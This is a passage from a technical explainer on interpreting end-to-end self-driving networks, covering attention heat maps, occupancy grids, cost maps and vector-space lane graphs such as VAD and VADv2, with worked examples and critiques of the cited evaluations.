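In the published examples, the queried place held a cyclist, another vehicle or a traffic light, and the attention fell on that object in the image or slightly to one side of it. Chitta and colleagues also checked one random place per scene in their validation data. In 79.67% of scenes, the patch with the highest weight contained the type of thing the network predicted for that place. This figure is hard to judge without a chance rate, since many patches of a street scene contain road. It also tests the network's labels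 rather than its driving. A version that predicted the path without the attention step scored 33.63, compared with 65.10 for the full network, on a measure that combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. This shows that attention matters to the design as a whole, but an individual map could still be a poor explanation of a particular turn.

### Newer maps

Some researchers try to train networks to produce clearer heat maps. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) started from TCP, a network that drives in CARLA with one camera. They added a training term that rewards different feature maps for peaking in different parts of the image. They then drew heat maps from the last layer of the image encoder and compared them with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. On average, the highlighted area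 covered 27–33% of the boxes, depending on the simulated town, up from 6–9%. The driving score on one set of routes rose from 53.1 to 61.9, but stop-sign violations also increased.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that better interpretability goes with safer driving. Their driving results are good, but their evidence about the maps is weaker. Only about 1% or 2% of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes, both before and after the change, so if the maps now cover several times more of the boxes, the highlighted area has probably just grown. The amount of highlighting also correlated only weakly with steering, at 0.12 and 0.19 for the network's two output branches. Varied features may improve driving whether or not they make the maps more faithful.

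In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used changes in the network's output to make the heat map. They studied three networks, including UniAD, that plan a trajectory from six cameras. Their method divides the images into small regions and searches for those that meet two conditions. The trajectory should stay close to the original when the network is given only these regions (sufficiency), and it should change a lot when they are removed (necessity). Using both conditions helps because blanking out part of an image can disturb a network simply by making the image look strange. The search is slow, taking about 21 minutes per scene for UniAD.

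The shape of the map helps predict bad plans, at least in open-loop tests. Three statistics measure how concentrated the map is overall, within each camera and across cameras. They separated trajectories that would hit something from those that wouldn't with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the number and arrangement of visible objects scored only 0.55 to 0.64.

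### Attention without influence

A network can give an image patch a high attention weight and then make little use of it. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, explain that attention has to cover anything that might matter, such as the bushes where road signs often stand, before later layers detect whether a sign is there. They therefore masked each highlighted blob in turn and kept only those whose removal affected the steering prediction.

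*Discrete-WAM* (2026) reports that a driving network's attention was consistently high in the upper sky, yet hiding the upper part of the image made the trajectories only slightly worse. The paper suggests that the sky serves partly as an "attention sink", a place to put weight that has to go somewhere, and partly as a place where the network holds information about the whole scene. If those patches do hold such information, high attention there doesn't show that the network is using what appears in that part of the image. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), which describes another planner, cautions that its own attention maps illustrate "spatial reading patterns rather than causal contributions".

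*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) reports the largest test. It used PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects and a road map instead of camera images, so an experimenter can delete one car without changing anything else. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed each object in turn and called it relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 m/s or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They then checked whether the objects with high attention weights were the same ones. The table gives the results for one way of adding up the attention weights, with a loose cut-off for the first two columns and a strict one for the last.

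| Scene | Relevant objects found, when there is one | Relevant objects found, when there are two | Flagged objects that are relevant, when attention flags one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane | 98.3% | (no such scenes) | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

When two objects mattered, attention highlighted about half of them. In one junction scene, it highlighted the car directly ahead but not the car crossing the ego vehicle's path. The car ahead was leaving the junction and had no effect on the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT may have learned to focus on the car ahead because it imitates a rule-based driver that sets its speed based on that car.

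The last column probably makes attention look worse than it is. The thresholds are so high that a car that slows the plan by 1 m/s counts as irrelevant. They were set that high because merely reordering the object list can change PlanT's output by nearly the threshold amount. The percentages also may not apply to networks that work from images, since PlanT doesn't.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VLG-Drive*, give the best evidence that attention shows what a planner uses. Their planner reads a grid of features from three cameras. When they replaced the 5% of cells with the most attention with the average feature from the same camera, the planned positions moved by 0.717 metres on average. Replacing the same number of random cells moved them by 0.066 metres, and replacing the 5% with the least attention moved them by less than a millimetre. This test included a random control, which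 NVIDIA's shift test lacked, but it covered only 12 scenes.

The two results are compatible. The most attended cells can matter far more as a group than the rest, even if attention is a poor guide to which of two cars made the planner brake. Removing the car is a much more reliable way to answer that question than looking at the attention weights.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains what a network has learned should then change drastically. Plain gradient maps did change, and so did those of Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards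 negative gradients during the backward pass, produced practically the same maps for the randomized networks. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

The study tested classifiers and did not include NVIDIA's method. That method is well worth testing the same way, because its last step multiplies by early activations, which respond to edges. Masking and shifting tests partly address this concern, because they measure the trained network's output. But road edges matter for steering, so a map that only traced edges might also do quite well in a shift test.

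### Tracking and the future path

Even a faithful map shows where the network gets its information and not what it extracts. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, make this objection and add that such maps highlight only the most prominent of the several factors behind a driving decision. A bright patch on a pedestrian could mean that the network has registered her position, her direction of movement or just that something is on the kerb. (Sparse autoencoders can narrow this down by giving each learned feature its own map.)

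A heat map's highlight can stay on a cyclist for ten seconds without the network tracking the cyclist. PilotNet and the standard version of NEAT receive one image at a time and keep nothing from the previous one, so they detect the cyclist anew in every frame. Tracking would mean carrying the cyclist's position forward, for instance while a van blocks the view and the image has no cyclist to highlight. With a network that receives several frames, researchers could mask the cyclist in only the earlier frames and check whether the output changes.

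Heat maps give even less evidence about a future path. In the VLG-Drive tests, the strip of road that the human driver went on to use made up 2.19% of the grid but received 12.89% of the attention. Replacing its features moved the planned positions by 0.414 metres, compared with 0.043 metres for random cells. The planner also attended more to the left camera than the right on left turns, and more to the right camera on right turns. These results don't establish that the network forms a plan, because the planner receives the turn command as an input, and even a purely reactive network would have to attend to the road ahead, where the lane edges and traffic are.

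*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) divides the car's surroundings into two-metre squares and estimates how much an object in each square could alter the car's path. The resulting map changes with the intended turn. Although this looks more like foresight, the map measures the planner's sensitivity to other vehicles, and the intended turn is again given in advance.

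In the stop-line example, a perfect heat map would highlight the line whether the braking rule or the planner was in control, because both need the distance to it. The planner's activations also encode future positions, such as "25 metres along after two seconds". To find these, researchers have to decode the activations themselves, for example with linear probes.

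## What do occupancy grids reveal?

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and gives each one a probability of being occupied, from 0 (certainly free) to 1 (certainly occupied). Unlike a heat map, which colours parts of the camera image, it shows how far away things are. The grid doesn't need a label for an object, so a mattress on the motorway can fill cells just as a car does.

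### Adding up weak evidence

Occupancy grids began as a way for a robot to navigate with poor sensors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* describes how Hans Moravec's laboratory used cheap sonar units made for the autofocus of Polaroid cameras. The beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo gave the distance to an obstacle but not its exact direction. The team therefore mapped locations instead of objects. Each echo slightly raised the evidence for an obstacle in an arc of cells at the measured distance, and strongly lowered it in the wedge between the robot and the arc. Echoes from other positions then lowered the evidence in the parts of the arc that were empty and raised it where there was an obstacle.

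In *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation*, Elfes (1989) treats each cell as either occupied or empty. The two probabilities add up to 1, and 0.5 means "unknown". New readings change the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds (the probability of "occupied" divided by the probability of "empty").

An unknown cell has odds of 1. Suppose a sonar reading would on its own move such a cell to 0.7. It multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A second, independent reading of the same strength does so again:

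- odds = 1 × (7/3)² = 49/9, or about 5.4
- probability = 49/(49 + 9), or about 0.84

A third reading of 0.3, which is equally strong evidence in the opposite direction, multiplies the odds by 3/7 and brings the cell back to 0.7. An engineer with a log of the readings can work out exactly why a cell has its value.

The rise from 0.7 to 0.84 assumes that the two echoes are independent. If both bounced off the same smooth wall in the same misleading way, the second adds no information and the cell should stay at 0.7. Lecture slides from the University of Washington list further assumptions: the cells don't depend on each other, the robot knows its own position, and the map is static. The last assumption is false on a road. av2's software documentation, *Bayesian Occupancy Grids*, gives one remedy, which is to let old evidence fade by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a number below 1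 at each step. With a factor of 0.9, the cell at 0.84 falls to about 0.64 after ten steps without a new reading.

### From camera images to cells

A camera network learns the whole step from images to cell probabilities, with no hand-written rule for how much each observation counts. Much of the research uses Occ3D, a benchmark built partly on nuScenes, which is a public set of drives recorded with six cameras in Boston and Singapore. Occ3D's nuScenes grid extends 40 metres from the car to the front, back and each side, and is 6.4 metres high. Its cells are 0.4 metres wide, so there are 200 × 200 × 16, or 640,000, in total. For each cell, the network estimates the probability that the cell is free and the probability of each of 17 classes, such as car, pedestrian or "others". The road surface is one of these classes, so an occupied cell isn't always an obstacle.

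The first layers turn each image into features. The network then has to place these features in 3D space, which is hard because a pixel gives a direction but no distance. *Seeing 3D Occupancy Through Scene-Adaptive Projection* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this.

Forward projection starts from the image. For each image patch, the network estimates how likely the content is to be at each distance, then spreads the patch's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If a bumper has a 70% chance of being 12 metres away and a 30% chance of being 14 metres away, the cell at 12 metres receives the patch's feature values multiplied by 0.7, and the cell at 14 metres receives them multiplied by 0.3.

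Backward projection starts from the cell. The network uses each camera's known position and angle to compute where the cell would appear in the images, then collects the features there. All cells along one line of sight from a camera project to the same point in its image. Cells in the air in front of a van, in the van and on the hidden road behind it therefore receive much the same features, and later layers have to distinguish them.

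Many networks first gather the features in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map seen from above, and then split each column of the map into heights. Wu and colleagues build such a map by forward projection and refine it by backward projection. They use a separate, pretrained depth network to choose the heights at which their network samples features, so that it samples fewer points in empty air. The depth network is off by 1.53 metres on average, or almost four cells. An error in depth moves an object along the line of sight, so their network also searches nearer and farther along that line for misplaced features.

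The network usually also combines frames from several moments. It shifts the features of earlier frames to account for the car's movement, which lines up buildings and parked cars but not moving ones. *SelectOccFlow* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts cells by how they are likely to behave. At the finest scale, it uses 16 frames of history for stable cells and three for cells that probably hold something moving, where it also searches around the expected position. Using history this way raised RayIoU, one of the scores described below, from 40.2 to 43.1.

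Using earlier frames, an occupancy grid could also keep showing a cyclist while a van blocks the view, which a heat map can't do. The usual scores hardly measure this, because Occ3D's evaluation counts only cells visible to the cameras.

Training requires labels that show which cells were full. These come mostly from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. One lidar scan reaches only the surfaces facing the sensor, so dataset builders combine several. *Where Do the Gaussians Go?* (2026) notes that SurroundOcc, another set of labels for nuScenes, fuses scans from multiple frames. Networks trained on all the labelled cells, visible or not, can learn to fill in the far side of a van from the usual shape of vans. In the predicted grid, these guessed cells look the same as observed ones.

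### How good the grids are

The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU). *RayOcc* (2026) defines it as the number of cells the network correctly marked as filled, divided by that number plus the false alarms and misses. The mean IoU over all classes is called mIoU.

IoU penalizes position errors more heavily for small objects than for large ones. If a network places a ten-cell-long car one cell too far away, the predicted and true positions share nine of the eleven cells they cover, so the IoU is 0.82. For a pedestrian one cell deep, the same error gives an IoU of zero. Researchers therefore also use RayIoU, which simulates lidar rays passing through the grid and counts a ray as correct if the first surface it hits is within one, two or four metres of the true distance.

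Wu and colleagues' network reaches an mIoU of 46.6% on Occ3D. Its IoU is 84.7% for the road surface, 57.7% for cars, 34.6% for pedestrians and 15.7% for "others". Lidar in the car helps somewhat, and *GaussianOcc3D* (Doruk and Ates, 2026), which combines it with cameras, reports an mIoU of 49.4%.

The low score for "others" matters because unnamed obstacles are one of the main reasons to use a grid. *FDR-Occ* (2026) reports a similar gap on recordings from Waymo's cars, where BEVFormer, an older network, scores 7.18% on "general objects" and 36.06% on vehicles. These figures probably understate how well the grids detect obstacles. If a network fills the right cells but labels a pallet as a barrier, the grid still shows an obstacle there, but it counts as a miss in the score for "others". A more useful measure would be how many of the pallet's cells the network marked as filled, whatever the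 label.

Darkness and snow reduce performance more. SelectOccFlow's main score (90% RayIoU and 10% motion accuracy) falls from 44.9 on clean images to 21.1 in simulated darkness and 12.7 in simulated snow.

### Where the contents are moving

Two pedestrians three metres from the car's path fill the same kind of cells, even if one is walking towards the path and the other away from it. The one walking towards it at 1.5 m/s will reach it in two seconds if she keeps walking. Wang and colleagues use a case like this to explain why a grid needs flow, an estimate of how fast and in which direction each cell's contents are moving.

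Their network's velocity estimates are off by 0.394 m/s on average, counting only movable objects whose cells the network correctly marked as filled. A pedestrian it missed entirely therefore doesn't raise the average. Flow labels are expensive, and *SelfOccFlow* (2026) presents a network that learns without them. For each cell, this network outputs one vector for where the contents came from and another for where they are going.

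Flow describes current movement. Extending it into the future, as in the two-second example above, assumes that the pedestrian neither stops nor turns.

### Tesla's occupancy networks

Tesla made occupancy networks widely known in 2022, when its engineers presented one at a research workshop and then at the company's AI Day. The network used video from the car's eight cameras to estimate whether each small volume of space was occupied and how whatever was in it was moving. The engineers wanted the car to avoid obstacles that fit no category in the training data. Tesla showed demonstrations but no benchmark scores, so outsiders can't easily compare its grid with the research networks.

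In 2022, Tesla used a separate planner to search for a trajectory, and occupancy was one of its inputs, along with lanes and moving objects. Tesla now describes occupancy as an auxiliary output that engineers can request from the end-to-end network. The displayed grid could look the same in both cases, but in the 2022 system it was clear how occupancy entered the driving decision.

### Gaussians in place of cells

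Most of the 640,000 cells contain only air, so computing them all is wasteful. Some recent networks instead describe the scene with thousands of Gaussians, which are soft ellipsoids that each have a centre, a size in three directions, a rotation, an opacity and a score for each class. *GaussianFlowOcc* (Boeder, Gigengack and Risse) uses 10,000 Gaussians, and *CGOcc* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,200.

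A Gaussian contributes most at its centre and less with distance. A round Gaussian with opacity *o* and width *s* contributes *o* × exp(−*r*²/2*s*²) at distance *r*. With an opacity of 0.8 and a width of 0.4 metres, the contribution is 0.8 at the centre, 0.49 one cell (0.4 metres) away and 0.11 two cells away. To produce a grid, the network adds up the contributions in each cell. Huang and colleagues convert the total into a probability with a learned formula, and base their initial estimate of the cell's class on an average over the overlapping Gaussians, weighted by contribution. Boeder and colleagues call a cell free if its total opacity is below a chosen threshold. Raising that threshold would remove faint obstacles from the grid without changing the network.

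Boeder and colleagues train without lidar. Their system renders the Gaussians into the camera views of up to six earlier and six later frames and compares the result with depth and class maps from pretrained image networks. A moving car would otherwise appear in the wrong place in those frames, so the network also learns how far to shift each Gaussian. Adding these shifts, a form of flow, raised the mIoU from 14.18% to 17.08%. The whole network processes about ten frames per second on one data-centre chip, roughly 50 times as many as GaussTR, an earlier Gaussian method.

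The accuracy is still far below that of Wu and colleagues' cell-based network, which learned from 3D labels. CGOcc also learned from 3D labels and reaches 31.10% (56.32% when scored only on whether each cell is filled, regardless of class). That is the best result in its own comparison table but well short of the cell-based network's 46.6%. For now, camera-only Gaussian networks like these mainly reduce computation rather than improve the grids.

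### Maps of what each place would cost

An occupancy grid doesn't contain a decision. A cost map comes closer, because it gives every place a price for the ego vehicle to be there, and a space-time cost map does so separately for each future moment. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, built a network of this kind at Uber. From ten lidar sweeps and a detailed road map, it produces a cost map for each half-second up to three seconds ahead. The planner then works as follows:

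1. Draw many paths that a car could physically follow, using straight lines, circles and curves of steadily changing steering, with accelerations between −5 and 5 m/s².
2. For each path, look up the cost of its position at each moment on the map for that moment, and add up the costs.
3. Follow the cheapest path.

Nobody can label the true cost of a patch of road, so the network learns by comparing paths. It is trained to give the human driver's path a lower cost than each randomly sampled path at every time step, by a margin that grows with the distance between them. The margin is larger if the sampled path hits something or breaks a traffic rule at that step. Suppose the human's position has a cost of 2, and a sampled path's position four metres away has a cost of 5. The gap is 3 but should be at least 4, so the error is 1. If the sampled path also runs a red light there, and that adds 10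 to the margin, the error is 11. Each training step corrects the sampled path with the largest error.

In tests on recorded traffic, 0.78% of the chosen paths overlapped another vehicle within three seconds. The figure was 1.72% for a network that directly imitated human paths, although its paths were closer to the human ones. Much of the improvement came from the extra margin for violations, since removing it raised the figure to 1.40%. Training the network to also report detected vehicles and their predicted movements hardly affected collisions. Removing both these outputs and the margin raised the figure only slightly further, to 1.42%.

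In this design, unlike one with an auxiliary grid, the readable map determines the driving. Raising the costs along the chosen path far enough would make the planner pick another. An engineer can also see the rejected alternatives. If the car stayed in its lane behind a stopped lorry, the engineer can check whether the planner's candidates included a path around the lorry and, if so, what that path cost and at which moment its cost became high.

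However, the map doesn't show why a patch has a high cost. It may be because a car will be there or because human drivers rarely go there. The detected vehicles don't help distinguish these cases, because the network computes them in a separate branch that the cost map doesn't depend on. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by using predicted occupancy explicitly as a cost, so that the areas the planner avoids match the occupancy the system displays.

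Later work reduced the need for special inputs. *MP3* (2021) drives without a detailed road map. Its predicted occupancy can contain several possible futures at once, such as three routes for one vehicle at a junction, and its appendix shows sampled paths and their costs. ST-P3 extended cost maps to camera input. *DeepSTEP* (2023) describes it as a visual network that learns features for perception, prediction and path planning.

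Comparing paths by cost partly resembles decision-time planning. Zeng and colleagues' network computes its cost maps once and uses them for every candidate path. It can therefore reject a path because another car will probably be in the way, but it can't account for that car braking if the ego vehicle pulled out.

### Two paths through a grid

Elfes had already pointed out that a robot can calculate the risk of a path directly from the cells it crosses. Take a car that can drive straight on through cells with probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.70, or swerve through cells with 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. If the cells are independent, the chance that a path is clear is the product of the chances that each cell is empty:

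- straight: 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.26, so the collision chance is about 0.74
- swerve: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.84, so the collision chance is about 0.16

The swerve looks much safer, but neighbouring cells are rarely independent, because one object often fills several of them. If whatever fills a cell that is less likely to be occupied always fills the more likely ones too, the path's risk equals the highest probability among its cells. If a single small obstacle can be in only one of the cells, the path's risk is the sum of their probabilities.

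| Path | Independent cells | One object covering several cells | One small obstacle in a single cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Swerve | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Here the swerve is safer under every assumption, but over longer paths the choice of assumption can determine which path looks safer. Ten cells, each with a 0.10 probability of being occupied, give a collision chance of 0.65 if they are independent, but only 0.10 if they all belong to one lorry that is either there or not. The estimate that assumes independence also depends on the size of the cells. Dividing every cell on the swerve into two with the same probabilities raises the calculated risk from 0.16 to 0.30, although nothing on the road has changed.

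Camera grids make this worse, because their errors are correlated across cells too. A depth error shifts a whole car along the line of sight, which makes a row of cells wrong at once. The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. IoU is usually computed from only the most likely label for each cell, so a network can score well even if the cells it gives a 0.70 probability of being occupied are occupied only half the time.

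The car reaches the third cell later than the first, and a pedestrian in the third cell may have left by then. A proper calculation therefore also needs a forecast of the grid for each moment, ideally one that depends on the car's path.

### What a grid leaves out

A good grid shows where there is room to drive, including around objects that don't belong to any named category. It can also expose a missed object. If a car hits a pallet where the grid shows free space, perception probably failed. But other layers may have detected the pallet, and only the layers that draw the grid may have lost it. If the grid does show the pallet, either the planner made a poor choice or the driving output never used that part of the grid.

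An Occ3D-sized grid leaves out much of the junction from the beginning, which has a stop line 45 metres ahead and a pedestrian on the kerb. The line is out of range at first, and it still doesn't appear within 40 metres because paint doesn't fill a cell. The space beyond it looks free whether the traffic light is red or green. The pedestrian appears as a small column of filled cells with no flow. The grid doesn't show whether she is about to cross or is waiting for a friend, although the camera image may contain good clues.

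A grid also doesn't show which of its cells affected the planned trajectory. Thousands of cells are full at any moment, mostly with road, walls and trees, and the car may be braking because of two of them. Finding those two would require emptying some cells and seeing whether the trajectory changes, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did with whole objects.

The occupancy grid also doesn't show the chosen path. The grid would be the same for the braking rule, the planner at the stop line, and a car about to run the light. Some networks connect the grid to the path. UniAD, for example, uses its occupancy forecast to move its path away from cells that are likely to be full. Networks in which the grid is purely auxiliary have no such link.

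## What do vector-space lanes and objects reveal?

A vector-space representation describes a scene as a list of geometric items, such as lane lines, kerbs and cars, each with a position in metres. The list can include stop lines, which never appear in an occupancy grid. It can also record that one lane leads into another. These connections are very important at a junction, and a grid of filled and empty cells has no natural way to represent them.

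### What Tesla meant by "vector space"

In *Tesla AI day 2021*, Karpathy contrasted vector space with the camera image. Tesla's earlier networks marked kerbs and lines in each image separately. The marks looked accurate in the image, but the car could not use them to drive after software projected them onto the ground, because the projection needs a very precise depth for every pixel. A vehicle close to the car could also span five of the eight cameras, so no single image showed all of it. Tesla therefore trained one network to combine the images and output positions around the car directly.

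"Vector space" has a much broader meaning in mathematics, and people who study hidden layers use it in that sense. The state of a layer with 256 activations is a point in a 256-dimensional vector space. In Tesla's vector space, the coordinates (12, −2) could mean 12 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, but none of the 256 activations has a unit or an agreed meaning. Researchers need an experiment, such as a linear probe, to find out whether the activations encode a distance.

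Karpathy touched on this difference when he showed the network's memory, which stores features for each patch of ground near the car. Some features followed the centre of the road and others its edges. He described the memory as effectively a detailed map, but made of network features rather than "explicit items".

In 2021, even the outputs were less explicit than the name "vector space" suggests. They were still dense rasters (grids of values), which software in the car had to turn into lines, a slow process. Tesla's release notes for *FSD beta V10.11*, which a user posted on the Tesla Motors Club forum, describe a replacement network that predicts and connects lanes point by point.

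### The junction as a list

With an oncoming car added, the junction from the beginning might look like this in this form. The numbers are invented. Each pair of coordinates gives metres ahead of the ego vehicle and metres to its left, so a negative second number means the point is to the right.

| Item | Position | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Lane divider | (0, 1.8), (20, 1.8), (45, 1.8) | Points in order along the line |
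| Stop line | (45, 1.8), (45, −1.8) | |
| Lane A (the ego lane) | (0, 0), (20, 0), (45, 0) | Leads to lane B (straight on) and lane C (left) |
| Pedestrian | Box centred on (46, −4) | Standing still; 0.7 probability of staying, 0.3 of crossing |
| Oncoming car | Box centred on (80, 3.6) | 12 m/s towards the ego vehicle; 0.8 probability of going straight, 0.2 of turning across lane A |

The entries that record where lanes lead form a lane graph. *Lane Graph Estimation for Scene Understanding in Urban Driving*, by Zürn, Vertens and Burgard, defines the graph's nodes as anchor points on the lanes and its edges as the lane segments between them.

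A list like this is compact. VAD, a research network discussed below, describes the road with at most 100 lines of 20 points each, or 4,000 coordinates, whereas Occ3D's grid has 640,000 cells. The list also keeps each item separate, so a planner can look up the nearest car without first grouping cells into objects.

### From queries to lines and boxes

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that produces a list of objects and map lines from six camera images. The network first combines the images into a bird's-eye view of features. It then applies 300 agent queries, which are learned sets of numbers that it uses to look up other road users, or "agents". Each query gathers features from a few places in the bird's-eye view, and a small subnetwork decodes the result into one object with a class, position, size and orientation. The queries also exchange information with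 each other and with the map, and the network then predicts several possible paths for each object and a probability for each path. Another set of queries produces the map lines in much the same way.

During training, an algorithm pairs predictions with labelled objects so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. No query is assigned to an object in advance. Suppose prediction 1 is one metre from a labelled van and four metres from a labelled car, while prediction 2 is two metres from the van and nine from the car. Pairing prediction 1 with the van and prediction 2 with the car gives a total of 10 metres (1 + 9). The opposite pairing gives 6 metres (4 + 2), so the algorithm uses that one. The network learns to output "nothing here" for unpaired predictions.

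Training corrects the shape of only the predicted path that ended closest to where the road user went. If the network predicted that a car might turn or go straight, and the car went straight, the turning path loses probability but keeps its shape. This lets the network predict several different paths for one car instead of averaging them.

The list can also include things that no camera currently shows. Karpathy played a clip in which a passing car briefly hid two others. A network that worked from single frames dropped the hidden cars, while one with a memory of earlier frames kept them. Tesla's labels encourage this because its labelling software works on recordings, so it can use later frames to determine a car's velocity, or where a pedestrian was while a van blocked the view.

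Maps became part of this list gradually. VectorNet, from 2020, represented road maps and vehicle movements as vectors, but it needed a finished map as input. According to Jiang and colleagues, HDMapNet later found lanes as coloured regions and then converted them to lines, and VectorMapNet predicted the map elements one after another. MapTR predicted them all at once. It also allowed a line's points to be listed from either end, since the line is the same in both directions. LaneGAP modelled the lane graph as whole paths, which keeps a lane continuous through a junction.

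### Why Tesla generates lanes one token at a time

In a workshop talk, *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023), Elluswamy called lanes "quite obnoxious to predict". Unlike a car, which is compact, a lane can run the length of the visible road, fork and merge. Even with a clear view, people sometimes disagree about whether a road has one lane or two.

He gave the example of a road that has a 60% chance of being one lane and a 40% chance of being two. A network that averages the two possibilities will predict something like one and a half lanes. If the single lane would be centred on the car, and the right-hand lane of two would be centred 1.5 metres to its right, the weighted average is 0.6 metres to the right, which is not the centre of a lane in either case.

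Tesla's solution resembles the way a language model writes. The network generates the lanes as a sequence of tokens, each chosen in light of the ones before it, so once it has settled on two lanes, everything that follows fits two lanes. In simplified form, the sequence for lane A might be:

1. Start at (0, 0).
2. Continue to (25, 0).
3. Fork at (45, 0).
4. Continue to (65, 0) and end.
5. Go back to the fork, continue to (55, 10) and end.

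Both branches begin at the same point, so later software doesn't have to infer whether they join. According to the release notes, the method can also predict lanes that cross, which is hard with a raster because two crossing lanes share cells.

Elluswamy also mentioned that the lane network receives navigation instructions to guide which lane to use, so some of its lane outputs may reflect the route as well as the road.

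### A missing turn

Suppose the route goes left at the junction but the car drives straight on. An occupancy grid does not help explain why, because the road surface is free in both directions, but the lane graph might. Lane C is the short lane that curves left through the junction, and lane D is the side street.

| Lane | Really leads to | Leads to, in the network's graph |
|---|---|---|
| A (ego lane) | B and C | B |
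| C | D | D |

The network found all four lanes but missed the connection from A to C. Without it, no chain of connections leads from A to D, so a planner that follows the graph can't turn left even when the junction is clear. If the graph had contained the connection and the car still went straight, an engineer would look for the fault in the planning.

This diagnosis assumes that the planner uses the graph. One could test that by restoring the connection inside the network and seeing whether the car then turns.

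VAD could not have displayed this error, because its map contains lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings but no connections between lanes. Jiang and colleagues leave the lane graph to future work, along with road signs, traffic lights and speed limits.

### How VAD plans with its items

VAD also has one query for the ego vehicle, which attends first to the agent queries and then to the map queries. A small subnetwork combines the result with a command (turn left, turn right or go straight) and outputs a three-second trajectory.

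In the version for open-loop tests, all the camera information the planner receives comes through these items, so the displayed list is more relevant to the driving than a purely auxiliary one would be. But the planner receives the queries themselves, plus only the items' positions in decoded form. A query can hold much more information than the list displays. For instance, it could encode that a pedestrian is looking at her phone. The decoded box could also be wrong about something that the query encodes correctly.

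The list plays a second part in training, where three penalties push the trajectory away from bad positions:

- **Collision.** At each future moment, the planned position should be at least 3 metres from the nearest road user lengthwise and 1.5 metres sideways. A position 2.2 metres behind a car and 1 metre to its side costs 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.
- **Road edge.** The path should stay at least 1 metre from the road boundary. Passing it at 0.4 metres costs 0.6.
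- **Lane direction.** The cost is the angle between the path and the nearest lane divider, if there is one within 2 metres.

The penalties use the network's own predictions, and only those with a confidence of at least 0.5. If the network fails to detect a parked car, the collision penalty for hitting it is zero. The penalties also apply only during training. When VAD drives, nothing checks the planned path against the predicted boxes, so the path could run through a car that VAD has detected.

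### What the ablations found

To see which parts mattered, Jiang and colleagues tested versions of VAD with some of them left out or replaced. They used open-loop tests on nuScenes:

| Version | Average distance from the human path (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Ego query ignores the map | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Ego query ignores other road users | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| No penalties | 0.76 | 0.28 |
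| Road-edge penalty only | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Lane-direction penalty only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Collision penalty only | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Map as a raster, no road-edge or lane-direction penalty | 0.74 | 0.39 |

The clearest result is that the version with a raster map had more collisions than the version with a vector map (0.39% compared with 0.26%) when both lacked the same penalties. The raster version's paths were still slightly closer to the human ones.

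The other results are harder to interpret. Ignoring all other road users raised the planner's collision rate by only 0.04 percentage points, although one would expect such a planner to crash constantly. Most likely the test is too easy, since a car in recorded traffic can avoid most collisions by carrying on as before. The differences are also tiny. All of nuScenes has about 40,000 labelled moments (1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, with two labels a second), so 0.04% is about 16 moments, and the test used only part of the dataset. I would not read much into the collision penalty ranking last of the three.

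In the same experiments, also giving the network the ego status reduced the distance from the human path from 0.72 to 0.37 metres, a much larger effect than that of any change to the lanes or objects.

### How VADv2 displays its alternatives

VAD outputs a single trajectory, so it can't show what else the car might have done. Its successor VADv2, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first described, scores a fixed vocabulary of 4,096 trajectories. In the later conference version, *VADv2*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) build the vocabulary from recorded driving. They start with a random three-second path and keep adding the path whose endpoint is farthest from the endpoints already chosen.

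Each path in the vocabulary then acts as a query that attends to the map items, road users, traffic lights, stop signs, and features from the front camera. The network adds the route and the ego status and gives the path a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest setup, the car follows the path with the highest score.

During training, the path closest to the human driver's counts as correct and the rest as wrong. If half the drivers at similar turns waited and half went, the network does best by giving high scores to both options rather than to a compromise between them. A second training term, the conflict loss, lowers the scores of paths that would cross a road boundary or hit another road user. Unlike VAD's penalties, it uses the recorded movements of those road users, so it penalizes a path that would hit a car even if the network failed to detect that car.

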